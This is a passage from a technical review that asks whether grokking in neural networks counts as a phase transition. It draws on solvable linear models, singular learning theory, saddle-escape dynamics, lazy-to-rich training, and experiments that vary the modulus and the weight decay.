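The singularity is in the final loss as a function of λ. With at least as many examples as dimensions, the final test loss is zero. With fewer examples, the training inputs don't vary in d − N directions, so a fraction 1 − 1/λ of the initial test loss remains. The final loss therefore rises linearly from zero as λ increases past 1, again with exponent 1.

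This count of unseen directions holds on average at any size, so the kink comes mostly from letting training run forever. The delay, however, diverges because the system is infinitely large. In a small system with d = N, the smallest variance is still above zero, so the delay is finite.

Weight decay removes the singularity because it keeps every direction's rate of change above zero. The final loss in Levi and colleagues' formula then becomes a smooth function of λ. A magnetic field smooths a magnet's continuous transition in the same way. Most grokking experiments use weight decay, so under this model they would show a crossover.

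### Two solutions that exchange stability

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) studies classification instead. Two clusters of points with opposite labels differ along one axis and have random noise in d other directions. If the clusters have no spread along that axis, the task is equivalent to a simpler one in which N random points in d dimensions all have the same label. The student classifies each point x by the sign of S·x + b. The correct answer doesn't depend on x, so the student should rely on the bias b, and any use of the weights S fits noise.

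The outcome depends on whether some plane through the origin has all the training points on one side. If one does, fitting the noise keeps lowering the training loss, so the weights and the bias grow at a fixed ratio and test accuracy stays below 100 percent. If none does, the weights stop at a finite size while the bias keeps growing, and test accuracy approaches 100 percent.

Wendel proved in 1962 that, for random points, the probability that such a plane exists equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The table shows how this probability changes with size.

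| d/N | N = 20 | N = 200 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 18% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 68% | 92% | over 99.999% |
| 0.60 | 82% | 99.8% | over 99.999% |

All the curves cross at exactly d/N = 1/2, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent is about 1.3/√N wide. The change therefore passes two of the physicists' tests, because it sharpens with size around a shared transition point. In the limit of many dimensions and examples, the long-time outcome is a non-analytic function of d/N, with the generalizing solution stable below 1/2 and the overfitting solution stable above it.

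Whether this transition has a critical exponent also depends on the choice of order parameter. After long training, the ratio of the size of the weights to the size of the bias is zero below the threshold. Above it, the ratio equals the margin M, the distance from the best separating plane to the nearest training point. Near the threshold, M grows in proportion to d/N − 1/2, so the ratio has a critical exponent of 1. The final test error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1/(σM), where σ is the strength of the noise. Lowering σM from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the error from 2.3 to 0.003 percent. As d/N falls toward the threshold, the error vanishes faster than any power of the distance from it, so accuracy has no critical exponent even though the transition is real.

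### How the delay diverges

When d/N is just below 1/2, the overfitting solution is only slightly unstable. Training first moves towards it, stays nearby for a long time and then moves to the generalizing solution. In simulations with 40,000 examples, Beck and colleagues saw significant grokking only when d/N approached 1/2 from below. Test accuracy started to rise at once, but with the Adam optimizer and d/N = 0.495 it first stayed at chance.

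To calculate the delay, they replaced the training set with just two points on a line, one at −1 and the other at 1 − 2λ. With strong noise and λ close to 1/2, the test loss reaches a given low level later than the training loss by a factor of

2·exp(½·ln²(1 − 2λ)).

The factor is about 28 at λ = 0.45 and about 80,000 at λ = 0.495, growing faster than any power of 1/(1 − 2λ). Measuring accuracy instead gives a power law in the same model, but the exponent depends on the accuracy level chosen. It is about 1.3 for 90 percent and 1.6 for 95 percent, whereas a magnet's critical exponents don't depend on such a cutoff.

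Beck and colleagues find that the time to reach 95 percent accuracy diverges only if λ approaches the threshold of 1/2 and the noise becomes infinitely strong. At a fixed noise level, the bias catches up with the slowly growing weights after a finite time, even at the threshold. Perfect generalization also depends on the idealization that the clusters do not spread out along the axis that separates them. When they do, final accuracy can stay below 100 percent even for λ = 0.4.

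In both linear models, a phase transition in d/N causes the delay, but the late improvement is not itself the transition. At any fixed ratio below the threshold, the loss changes smoothly with time, even in an infinite system. Grokking could therefore result from critical slowing down near a phase transition without itself being a phase transition.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points of this kind, and suggest that different cases might fall into universality classes, groups of systems with the same critical behaviour. The delay diverges differently in their two models. For modular arithmetic, they treat the fraction of data used for training as the counterpart of d/N, because Power and colleagues found that grokking was most pronounced near the smallest fraction that still allowed generalization.

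We can roughly check whether the delay diverges as a power law by looking at how it changes with the amount of data. If it does, each percentage point of data removed should lengthen the delay by a larger factor than the last. With a threshold at 20 percent and an exponent of 2, going from 30 to 29 percent would add 23 percent to the delay, and going from 26 to 25 percent would add 44 percent. Power and colleagues reported a single figure of 40 to 50 percent per point for the whole range from 30 to 25 percent. That looks more like exponential growth, but the range is too narrow to rule out a power law with a different threshold or exponent.

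## Equilibrium and dynamical accounts of sudden change in training

In a thermodynamic phase transition, a system's equilibrium state changes as a control parameter, such as temperature, varies. Grokking experiments usually show a change over time while the training settings stay fixed.

A sudden change over time can still depend on a phase transition. Undisturbed water held at a constant −5 °C can stay liquid for hours and then freeze within seconds. It freezes only because ice is the equilibrium state at that temperature and liquid water is metastable. A pencil balanced on its tip also stands still for a while and then falls quickly, but without any phase transition. A late drop in test loss could resemble either case.

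### When noisy gradient descent reaches equilibrium

Rubin and colleagues' equilibrium theory assumes Langevin dynamics, in which random noise pushes the weights equally hard in every direction, whatever their current values. Under these dynamics, the equilibrium probability of a set of weights depends only on its loss. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) explains that the probability current is also zero at equilibrium. Any small move from one set of weights to another is therefore as frequent as the reverse move, a property called detailed balance.

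Most networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Differences between batches add noise to the gradient, so the noise need not be equally strong in all directions. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, showed that SGD's long-run distribution follows the loss only if the noise is the same in every direction and at every point. Otherwise it follows a different function, whose lowest points need not be minima of the loss. In the image classifiers they measured, the noise covered only 0.3 to 2 percent of the possible directions.

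Random kicks can keep a model's weights circulating around a minimum even after the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. Two weights, x and y, are enough to show this if the loss is (x² + 4y²)/2 and each kick changes both weights by the same amount. A kick moves the weights away from the minimum along a diagonal, but y returns four times as fast as x, so they come back by a different path, first towards the x-axis and then along it. On average they circle clockwise, whether the kicks are positive or negative. In the long run x and y have a correlation of 0.8, whereas with equal noise in all directions they would be uncorrelated.

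*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) reports such currents in linear regression, where they make the weights oscillate. Chaudhari and Soatto followed a small network for 100,000 epochs and found slow periodic components in its weights, which purely random motion would not produce. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the result a non-equilibrium steady state. Some physicists argue that its currents help training explore wide valleys of the loss.

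The noise can also depend on the weights, as in the equations of *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021). If a network fits the training data so well that the gradient for each example is zero, every batch also has zero gradient and the noise vanishes. In Chaudhari and Soatto's networks, however, the noise looked almost the same 20 percent of the way through training as at the end, so the main departure from Langevin dynamics was that the noise was stronger in some directions than in others.

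An equilibrium theory may still be a good approximation for SGD. It is less useful when every step uses the whole training set, because training then has no noise and the starting point determines where it settles. Some networks grok under these conditions.

### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers another link between training and equilibrium. It studies the Bayesian posterior, which after n examples gives the weights w a probability proportional to

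φ(w)·e^(−n·L(w)),

where L is the average loss on the examples and φ is the probability before any data. This has the form of a thermal distribution, with 1/n in the role of the temperature.

The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient λ. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For example, λ is 1 for the loss x² + y² and 1/2 for the loss x² with y free. Making ε 100 times smaller cuts the volume by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. A low λ means many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

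The free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

F = n·L + λ·ln n + c,

where c hardly depends on n. With few examples, the posterior can favour a simple solution with a high loss. As n grows, the loss term outweighs the others, and the posterior moves to a more complex solution with a lower loss.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this move a Bayesian phase transition. By a dynamical transition they mean a move during training from a plateau near one stationary point of the loss to a plateau near another. They compared the two in a network that squeezes six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and many of the network's solutions are regular polygons. The pentagon, which represents only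 five of the inputs, has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. The hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. Their free energies are equal when

0.02055·n = 1.5·ln n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. Chen and colleagues then drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each n, and the hexagon took over between 600 and 700 examples, about where the formula puts it.

The switch is less sharp than the name suggests. By the same formula, the hexagon's share of the two rises from 10 percent at 477 examples to 90 percent at 721. Because the network has a fixed size of 18 parameters, this range stays fixed too, and a physicist would call the change a crossover. The switch would be sharper in larger networks if the free-energy differences grew with network size. For example, if all three numbers in the equation were 100 times as large, the switch would still come at 601 examples,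 but the range from 10 to 90 percent would shrink to two or three examples.

To study the dynamics, Chen and colleagues trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square. About a quarter of the 30 runs had a transition. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of known polygons, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. This pattern, which they call "opposing staircases", led them to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that each dynamical transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions.

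### How well the two kinds of transition match

Chen and colleagues saw eight different dynamical transitions. According to their free-energy calculations, six probably have a Bayesian counterpart. It is uncertain whether the other two do, because their counterparts would occur at small n, where the free-energy formula is unreliable.

But Chen and colleagues never observed the clearest Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, during SGD. By the formula, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon with 1,000 examples, yet runs that reached the pentagon did not go on to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues accept that neither kind of transition, Bayesian or dynamical, implies the other, since two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier.

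Further support comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to this setting and trained agents to find cheese in a grid. In most episodes the cheese could be anywhere, but in many others it was in the top-left corner. As training progressed, the agents first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight for the cheese. Averaged over 25 agents, the estimated λ was 28, 126 and 329 in these three stages. It rose quickly whenever the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward dropped.

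In Elliott and colleagues' setting, each training step brought new experience, so the amount of data grew with training time, as the theory assumes, whereas in grokking the training set is fixed. They say that even in their setting, nobody has formally worked out how the posterior relates to where SGD ends up.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used changes in λ to divide transformer training into stages, most of which coincided with changes in the networks' structure and behaviour. To explain this link, *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes that SGD late in training resembles diffusion through a porous material whose geometry λ describes. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the research programme as modelling the optimizer as an idealized Bayesian learner, deriving predictions from that model, and testing them in real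 networks. A successful test supports the prediction, but other theories of training may predict the same result.

Grokking fits the hypothesis poorly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with p = 53, using 100 seeds. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. If the generalizing solution has a lower λ and its loss is no higher, the posterior gives it more weight at every number of examples n, unless the constant terms favour memorization. There is then no critical n at which the preferred solution could change. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to indicate which solution is statistically preferable, and attribute the time at which training reaches it to the optimizer.

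Cullen and colleagues' measurements support this ranking better than their formulas do. For the experiment's network of 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give a λ of at most about 27,000 for memorization, if the hidden weights are treated as frozen, and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution. They point out that a trained network may be simpler than the typical generalizing solution. For its λ to fall below 27,000, the network would have to behave as if it had only a third of its neurons.

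### Escape from a saddle

Opposing staircases also occur in networks that learn by plain gradient descent, without a posterior. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in a row. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the task splits into independent modes, each connecting one pattern in the input with one in the output. A mode has a strength s in the data, and the network's version of it has a strength u that starts at a small value u₀. With τ as the inverse of the learning rate,

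τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u),

which gives

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st/τ)).

The product of two weights described earlier is the case s = 1. In general, the mode is half learned at time (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1), and going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4·τ/2s. The ratio of delay to rise is therefore

ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 4.4.

The table gives the values for s = 1 and τ = 1.

| Starting strength u₀ | Time until half learned | Time from 10 to 90 percent | Ratio |
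|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10^(−6) | 6.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 10^(−9) | 10.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The ratio rises very slowly as the starting strength shrinks. A ratio of 100 would require a starting strength of about 10^(−191).

The point where all weights are zero is a saddle. The loss falls from it in some directions, so the weights can move away without crossing a barrier. Because the slope is tiny nearby, weights that start close to the saddle move slowly at first and then faster. Saxe and colleagues note that the network's only local minima are the best solutions, so it has no metastable state.

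Adding a layer has a much larger effect. With three weight matrices, the same calculation gives

τ·du/dt = 3·u^(4/3)·(s − u).

If the three weights of a mode each start at 0.001, then u₀ is 10^(−9). With s = 1 and τ = 1, the mode takes about 1,000 time units to become half learned, but the rise still takes only about 2. The delay is therefore about 500 times as long as the rise, compared with 4.7 times for two matrices with the same u₀. A plot of this curve would look like a step, although only three weights are changing.

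Strong modes escape first, because the delay is roughly proportional to 1/s. If the strengths differ enough, the loss falls in steps. Each learned mode also adds one to the rank of the combined matrix, a simple measure of its complexity, so complexity rises in steps as the loss falls. This pattern alone is therefore weak evidence of a Bayesian transition.

The formula agreed reasonably well with simulations that started from small random weights, and with a nonlinear network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task. It is less clear whether larger networks move from saddle to saddle in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the connection is not fully established in realistic transformers. Weight decay can turn the saddle of a three-matrix network into a true minimum, which the network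 leaves only when noise carries it over a barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* proposes this mechanism.

Saxe and colleagues' solution describes how a network fits its training data. It explains a late jump but not why test performance lags behind training performance.

### Plateaus in on-line learning

A similar escape occurs in networks with very many inputs. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla analysed committee machines that add up the outputs of smooth hidden units and learn on-line, using each example only once. As the number of inputs N goes to infinity, the overlaps between student and teacher follow deterministic equations in which time t is the number of examples divided by N.

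The error first levels off in an unspecialized state like the one in Schwarze and Hertz's committee machines. Here this state is unstable, so small differences between the student's units grow exponentially until the units specialize and the error drops.

With random starting weights, the initial differences are of order 1/√N. If they grow as e^(ct), they become large after a time of about ln(N)/(2c). Increasing the number of inputs N from 100 to 10,000 therefore doubles the length of the plateau but doesn't change how long the drop after it takes. The drop becomes sharper relative to the plateau as N grows, but only logarithmically, and only because the initial differences shrink. An experimenter who rescaled each training curve by the length of its plateau could mistake this sharpening for a phase transition.

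On-line learning uses new examples at every step, so the training curve (error against steps) and the learning curve (error against number of examples) are the same plot. It also has no gap between training and test error, so the sudden drop in error after the plateau is another example of a sudden drop without grokking.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the gap between training and test performance to a change in how the network learns. Multiplying a network's output by a large factor α allows tiny changes in its weights to fit the training data. The hidden features then stay close to their random initialization, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. This is called lazy training. In rich training, the features adapt to the task.

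Their simplest example has D inputs and a target that is the square of the input's component along one direction. The student's hidden units compute h + εh²/2, where h is the summed input, so ε determines how well the initial features suit the task. A lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalize, while one that learns features needs a number proportional to D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the lazy network needs about 10,000 examples. With far fewer, it can fit the training set using its initial features and still generalize badly. If the features later turn towards the target's direction, the test loss falls.

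In this case, grokking happened under plain gradient descent, without weight decay, and the weights grew during training. Explanations of grokking that depend on shrinking weights therefore cannot cover every case. The result is also a problem for explanations that rely on noise to carry the network out of a metastable state.

Raising α lengthened the delay continuously, and a small enough α removed it. Changing α alone also made grokking gradually disappear in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. This looks more like a crossover than a threshold, although varying α at one network size cannot distinguish the two. As α goes to infinity, the network stays in the lazy regime and never generalizes well.

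Later work follows the same idea. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poorly chosen start in the lazy regime, which smaller initial weights or larger targets can avoid. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes mathematically how the network quickly converges to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the change from lazy to rich learning a phase transition, but the two phases are successive stages of one training run at fixed settings.

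### Phase transitions without equilibrium

Physicists also study phase transitions in systems that have no equilibrium state. One example is an infection that spreads between neighbours on a grid, from which people recover at a fixed rate. On an infinite grid, the infection dies out below a critical spreading rate and can persist forever above it. The spreading rate is the control parameter, and the long-run fraction of infected people is the order parameter. On a finite grid, the infection always dies out eventually, but above the critical rate the time this takes grows extremely fast with the size of the grid. Detailed balance fails because the infection cannot return once it has died out.

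*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* passes on a warning that "phase transition" is only a metaphor in deep learning, because training is far from equilibrium. The infection shows that this does not follow. A non-equilibrium transition still needs a control parameter, an infinite limit and a singularity, either in the long-run behaviour or in the time that the system takes to get there. Saxe and colleagues' jump does not qualify, because it becomes a step only as the starting weights go to zero. (Physicists who study quantum systems do use "dynamical phase transition" for singularities at definite times, but in infinitely large systems.)

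Some training results meet this standard. In Beck and colleagues' classifier, the long-run outcome of gradient descent changes at d/N = 1/2 without thermal noise, in the limit where the number of dimensions d and the number of examples N both go to infinity.

*Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) reports another possible phase transition, in a model where the student must learn from one relevant item hidden among others. The control parameter is how badly the student's initial weights are misaligned. In the theory, which takes the dimension d to be infinite, the initial speed of learning changes abruptly at a critical misalignment. In simulations, the change became clearer as d grew, and the results differed most from the theory near the critical point, as one would expect if finite size smooths out the transition.

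*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) finds a sharp transition after one training step in a solvable model, and maps where it occurs as the step size and the variance of the initial weights change. The same type of transition occurs when one adds a signal of strength θ to a large random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a band up to 2. An eigenvalue separates from the band only when θ exceeds 1. The squared overlap between the top eigenvector and the signal is zero below this threshold and 1 − 1/θ² above it.

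Training time can also drive a transition if learning is slow compared with some other process. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose neurons keep influencing one another. Their activity is chaotic at first and becomes stable as learning slowly strengthens a feedback signal. The paper classifies this change as a non-equilibrium transition, not a thermodynamic one. The feedback strength acts as a control parameter, and the activity has time to settle at each value. The networks in most grokking experiments have no such ongoing activity, so a similar argument would need some other fast process that settles while the weights slowly change.

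## Experiments that vary the size of the grokking task

Each theory of grokking has its own infinite limit, such as infinitely many inputs or neurons. Experimenters working with a real transformer have to choose which quantity to increase. Bi and colleagues chose the modulus p of modular addition, and in March 2026 they applied most of the physicists' tests for a phase transition to grokking.

### Why the modulus serves as the size

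A physicist enlarges a magnet by adding more spins of the same kind. Bi and colleagues argue that a wider or deeper network is a different model, not a larger copy. They instead raise the modulus p, which keeps the network and its training settings the same but enlarges the task, because the network has to distinguish more numbers and choose between more answers. They use only primes because a composite modulus has a structure of its own. With p = 15, for example, a network could learn remainders modulo 3 and 5 separately.

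The drawback is that the interacting parts of a network are its neurons and weights, and their number hardly changes with p. A network of fixed width can't fit an ever larger table, so letting p go to infinity at that width doesn't give a sensible thermodynamic limit. Bi and colleagues accept that capacity would eventually become a bottleneck, and they don't claim a theorem about the limit. They rely on the empirical finding that, for primes between 53 and 397, the measurements follow an orderly pattern when compared by p.

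Other studies enlarge the network instead. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses six network widths at p = 59, and *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* compares gradient avalanches, or bursts of gradient activity, across model sizes.

### A spectral order parameter

The order parameter of Bi and colleagues describes the network's internal state, not its answers. For each held-out pair of numbers, they record the 128 activations just before the output layer, averaged over the input positions. The covariance matrix of these activations has 128 eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, which give the variance along independent directions. The order parameter is

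m = ln[(λ₁ + … + λ₅) / (λ₆ + … + λ₁₂₈)].

If all directions carry equal variance, m is ln(5/123), or −3.2. If five directions carry 99 percent of it, m is 4.6. A rise in m means the network has concentrated its representation in a few directions, as expected when it replaces memorized answers with a few rotations.

Unlike Fourier progress measures, m can be computed without knowing the algorithm. The choice of five directions is practical. Using three leads to the same conclusion, but using ten weakens the separation. This is a little odd, because the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, so ten would have been a natural guess.

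All runs used the same small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads, and a weight decay of 1.0. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps, with batches of 512 examples. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 checkpoints, or 1,000 steps, and compared these averages across training fractions. The final value of m does not measure how long the network took to reach it, so the experiment is closer to measuring a learning curve than the delay in grokking.

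### What the two sweeps found

The coarse sweep covered a wide range of training fractions, and the fine sweep sampled the suspected transition more finely. With 50 seeds per setting, the coarse sweep had 6,500 runs for addition and the fine sweep had 3,300. The sweeps share four primes, so the fine sweep adds only two larger sizes, 307 and 397.

| | Coarse sweep | Fine sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
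| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Binder crossing | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Margin over a saturating susceptibility | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Binder minimum, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

In the coarse sweep, m rises gradually with the training fraction at small p and more steeply at large p. The Binder curves for different primes cross near a common fraction, and the crossings do not drift significantly with size. Subtraction and multiplication give similar results, with crossings at somewhat larger fractions.

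Bi and colleagues measured susceptibility as the variance of m across seeds and fitted two curves to its peak as a function of p. One is a power law, as at a phase transition, and the other levels off, as in a crossover. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, but both curves have two, so the comparison depends only on how closely each fits. If the criterion's assumptions hold, a margin of 11.4 makes the power law about 300 times as likely as the curve that levels off, and a margin of 16.8 makes it about 4,400 times as likely.

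The order of the transition remains open. In the coarse sweep, the Binder minimum extrapolates to about zero, which suggests a continuous transition. In the fine sweep, the minimum becomes negative at the two largest primes, which in a magnet would suggest a first-order transition. However, the coexisting phases of a first-order transition should also produce two groups of seeds, but the distribution of m has a single peak at those primes.

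### What the susceptibility test can rule out

The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and only 2.7 times in the fine sweep. The wider range would be enough to identify some crossovers. Over a similar range, from 10 to 75 spins, the susceptibility of the spin chain described earlier quadruples, but its growth slows so clearly that the saturating curve would fit it better than a power law.

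The comparison can't rule out other kinds of crossover. The saturating curve has the form 1 − e^(−bp), which can't grow faster than in proportion to p. If the peak followed p²/(p² + 1,000²), it would grow about 49-fold between p = 53 and p = 397 and level off only at much larger primes. A power law would fit much better than the saturating curve, even though the growth comes from a crossover. Bi and colleagues say that they tested a simple saturating curve, not every possible crossover. If each prime contributes one data point, the larger margin also comes from only six points.

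Bi and colleagues define susceptibility differently from physicists studying magnets. Physicists multiply the variance of the magnetization by the number of spins, whereas Bi and colleagues multiply the variance of m by the number of seeds, which is always 50. They correctly reply that a constant factor doesn't affect whether the peak grows. But the variance itself must then be growing, which standard scaling does not predict for a magnet even at its critical point.

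One possible reason is that m has no upper limit. If half the seeds end at 2 and half at 6, the variance is 4. If the higher value rises to 8 in a larger task, the variance becomes 9, even if the change with training fraction is no sharper. The growing peak is therefore evidence that seeds differ more in larger tasks, but weaker evidence of a diverging susceptibility. Dividing the variance by the squared difference between the two plateaus of m would separate the two effects.

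### A Binder cumulant without a symmetry

The quantity m is zero when the top five directions carry exactly half the variance. No symmetry fixes this zero, whereas in a magnet without a field, the equivalence of up and down fixes the zero of the magnetization.

This matters because the Binder cumulant depends on where zero is. If the values of m across seeds are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the cumulant is 0.54. Measuring the same values from the flat spectrum at −3.2 raises the mean to 6.2 and the cumulant to 0.63. A different zero could therefore also move the crossings.

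Bi and colleagues respond that crossings remain meaningful without the symmetry as long as m follows a finite-size scaling law with a single scaling variable. They therefore call the cumulant "Binder-like" and give no weight to its absolute values. Their argument is sound if the law holds, which can be tested directly by checking whether rescaled curves for all sizes fall on top of each other (a data collapse). They tried this on the coarse sweep, but the result depended on the method. One version fitted suspiciously well, and estimates of 1/ν, which sets how fast the transition narrows with size, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared.

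The agreement between crossings is also less striking than it looks. The fine sweep could detect crossings only between 0.36 and 0.46. Crossings scattered evenly over that range would average 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The observed crossings average 0.418, with a reported spread of 0.019. If that spread is a standard deviation, they cluster only moderately more tightly than evenly scattered crossings would. Bi and colleagues also discarded outlying crossings.

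The negative minima need not indicate a first-order transition either, because a distribution with a single peak and a long tail can also have a negative cumulant. For an exponential distribution, the cumulant is −1. With 50 seeds, a single outlier can make it negative. If every seed has m = 1, the cumulant is 0.67, and changing one seed to m = 4 lowers it to −0.20. Bi and colleagues checked whether trimming the tails weakens the negative values, and they treat the combination of negative minima and a single peak as unresolved.

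### A critical fraction that may depend on size

If addition has a true transition in the training fraction, the critical fraction should settle at a fixed value as p grows. Several results suggest it falls towards zero instead.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) found empirically that larger moduli need a smaller fraction of the table. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derived a law for this in two-layer networks. Early in training, the output layer fits the data using random hidden features. The gradient it passes back then moves each hidden neuron uphill on its own energy landscape. With the complete addition table, every peak of this landscape is a single Fourier frequency, a feature that generalizes. Removing examples distorts the landscape, but with high probability the peaks remain if at least on the order of p·ln p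 examples are left, where p is the modulus. The table has p² entries, so the fraction needed is of order (ln p)/p.

In Tian's experiments, which used 2,048 hidden neurons and 20 seeds per setting, test accuracy went from near 0 to near 1 around the boundary predicted by this law. Under the law, the required fraction falls by a factor of 2.2 between p = 149 and p = 397. A boundary at 0.42 for p = 149 would therefore move to about 0.19 for p = 397, far outside the fine sweep.

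*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that networks that keep their initial features, known as kernel models, instead need a constant fraction of the whole table, however large the table is. A fixed critical fraction would therefore be more surprising in grokking, where networks are supposed to learn features.

A falling threshold can also look like sharpening. Suppose the final state depends only on the number of examples divided by p·ln p. The rise, plotted against the training fraction, would then be five times narrower at p = 397 than at p = 53. But its width relative to the threshold would be the same at every size, as in a crossover. This can't fully explain the results of Bi and colleagues, because their crossings stay near the same fraction. Still, sharpening along the fraction axis is not sufficient evidence of a transition.

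The fixed training budget may explain the disagreement. With 40 percent of the table, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only 325 for p = 397. Larger primes might need a smaller fraction of the data, but they also get fewer passes through it, and the two effects could roughly cancel over this range. The networks also differ, and nobody has tested the budget explanation by training the same transformer with several budgets.

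Some runs near the boundary may have ended too early to generalize. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 16 seeds per setting at p = 113 for up to 40,000 epochs. None generalized with 25 percent of the table, 11 did with 30 percent, and all 16 did with 40 percent. The 11 successful runs at 30 percent first passed 50 percent test accuracy between epochs 28,861 and 37,838, so a shorter limit would have stopped many of them before they generalized, and a longer one might have allowed some of the other five to generalize.

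### One data split and one network

Opus and Lu decline to interpret their three success rates as an effect of the training fraction, because they tested each fraction with only one random choice of training pairs, and the rates could partly reflect that choice. Bi and colleagues have a similar problem, because all 50 seeds for each prime and fraction shared one data split. They fixed the split so that differences between seeds would come only from initialization and optimization, but as a result the 50 seeds can't be used to measure how far the transition would move with another split. Physicists call such fixed randomness quenched disorder, and they average over many samples of it before drawing conclusions about a transition.

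Using a fixed network is another problem, because whether grokking occurs can depend on network size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) trained two-layer transformers of widths from 10 to 1,000 on half of a modular division table, with ten seeds per setting. Small networks that could learn the task generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. Generalization was delayed in all ten seeds only at larger sizes, starting roughly where networks memorized random labels faster than they learned to divide.

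The network size at which this happened depended on the prime. From results up to p = 139, Song and Ye extrapolated that no network would grok consistently above p ≈ 168. At p = 197 and p = 199, no network size they tried produced a delay in all ten seeds. Their task and architecture differ from those of Bi and colleagues, but both studies used about half the table or slightly less. Some runs at the largest primes in the fine sweep may therefore have generalized without a delay. The measured boundary would then separate networks that learn the rule from networks that don't, without showing whether they learn it late.

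### Weight decay as the control parameter

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, kept p at 97 and varied the weight decay instead. In 210 runs of a transformer with 0.82 million parameters, hardly any networks grokked at the lowest values and nearly all did from 0.1 to 2.0. At 10, all attention heads ended up with identical patterns. The midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve places the boundary between memorization and grokking at a weight decay of 0.0158, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.0109 to 0.0200. Such a curve has a midpoint whether or not there is a transition, so the fit shows where the change happens but not that it is sharp.

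Verma also fitted the time to grok with a power law that diverges at this threshold, and got an exponent of 0.757. The time fell from 1,090 epochs at a weight decay of 0.1 to 83 epochs at 2.0. These two points alone give an exponent of 0.81 if the time diverges at the threshold of 0.0158, and 0.86 if it diverges at zero. Both points are too far from the threshold to show that the time diverges there.

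Verma compared models with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters at weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, with ten seeds each. The lowest weight decay is below the estimated threshold and the other two are far above it, so the experiment can't show whether the boundary narrows with size. Verma calls the grid insufficient for a data collapse. At a weight decay of 1.0, the smallest model grokked reliably, while the attention heads of the largest became identical.

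A later set of 280 runs covered seven weight decays near the boundary, four arithmetic operations and the two smaller models. The estimated weight decay threshold was 0.0077 for the small model and 0.0128 for the medium one, but the confidence intervals overlap, so these runs show no clear trend with size. Other architectures had thresholds up to 0.051.

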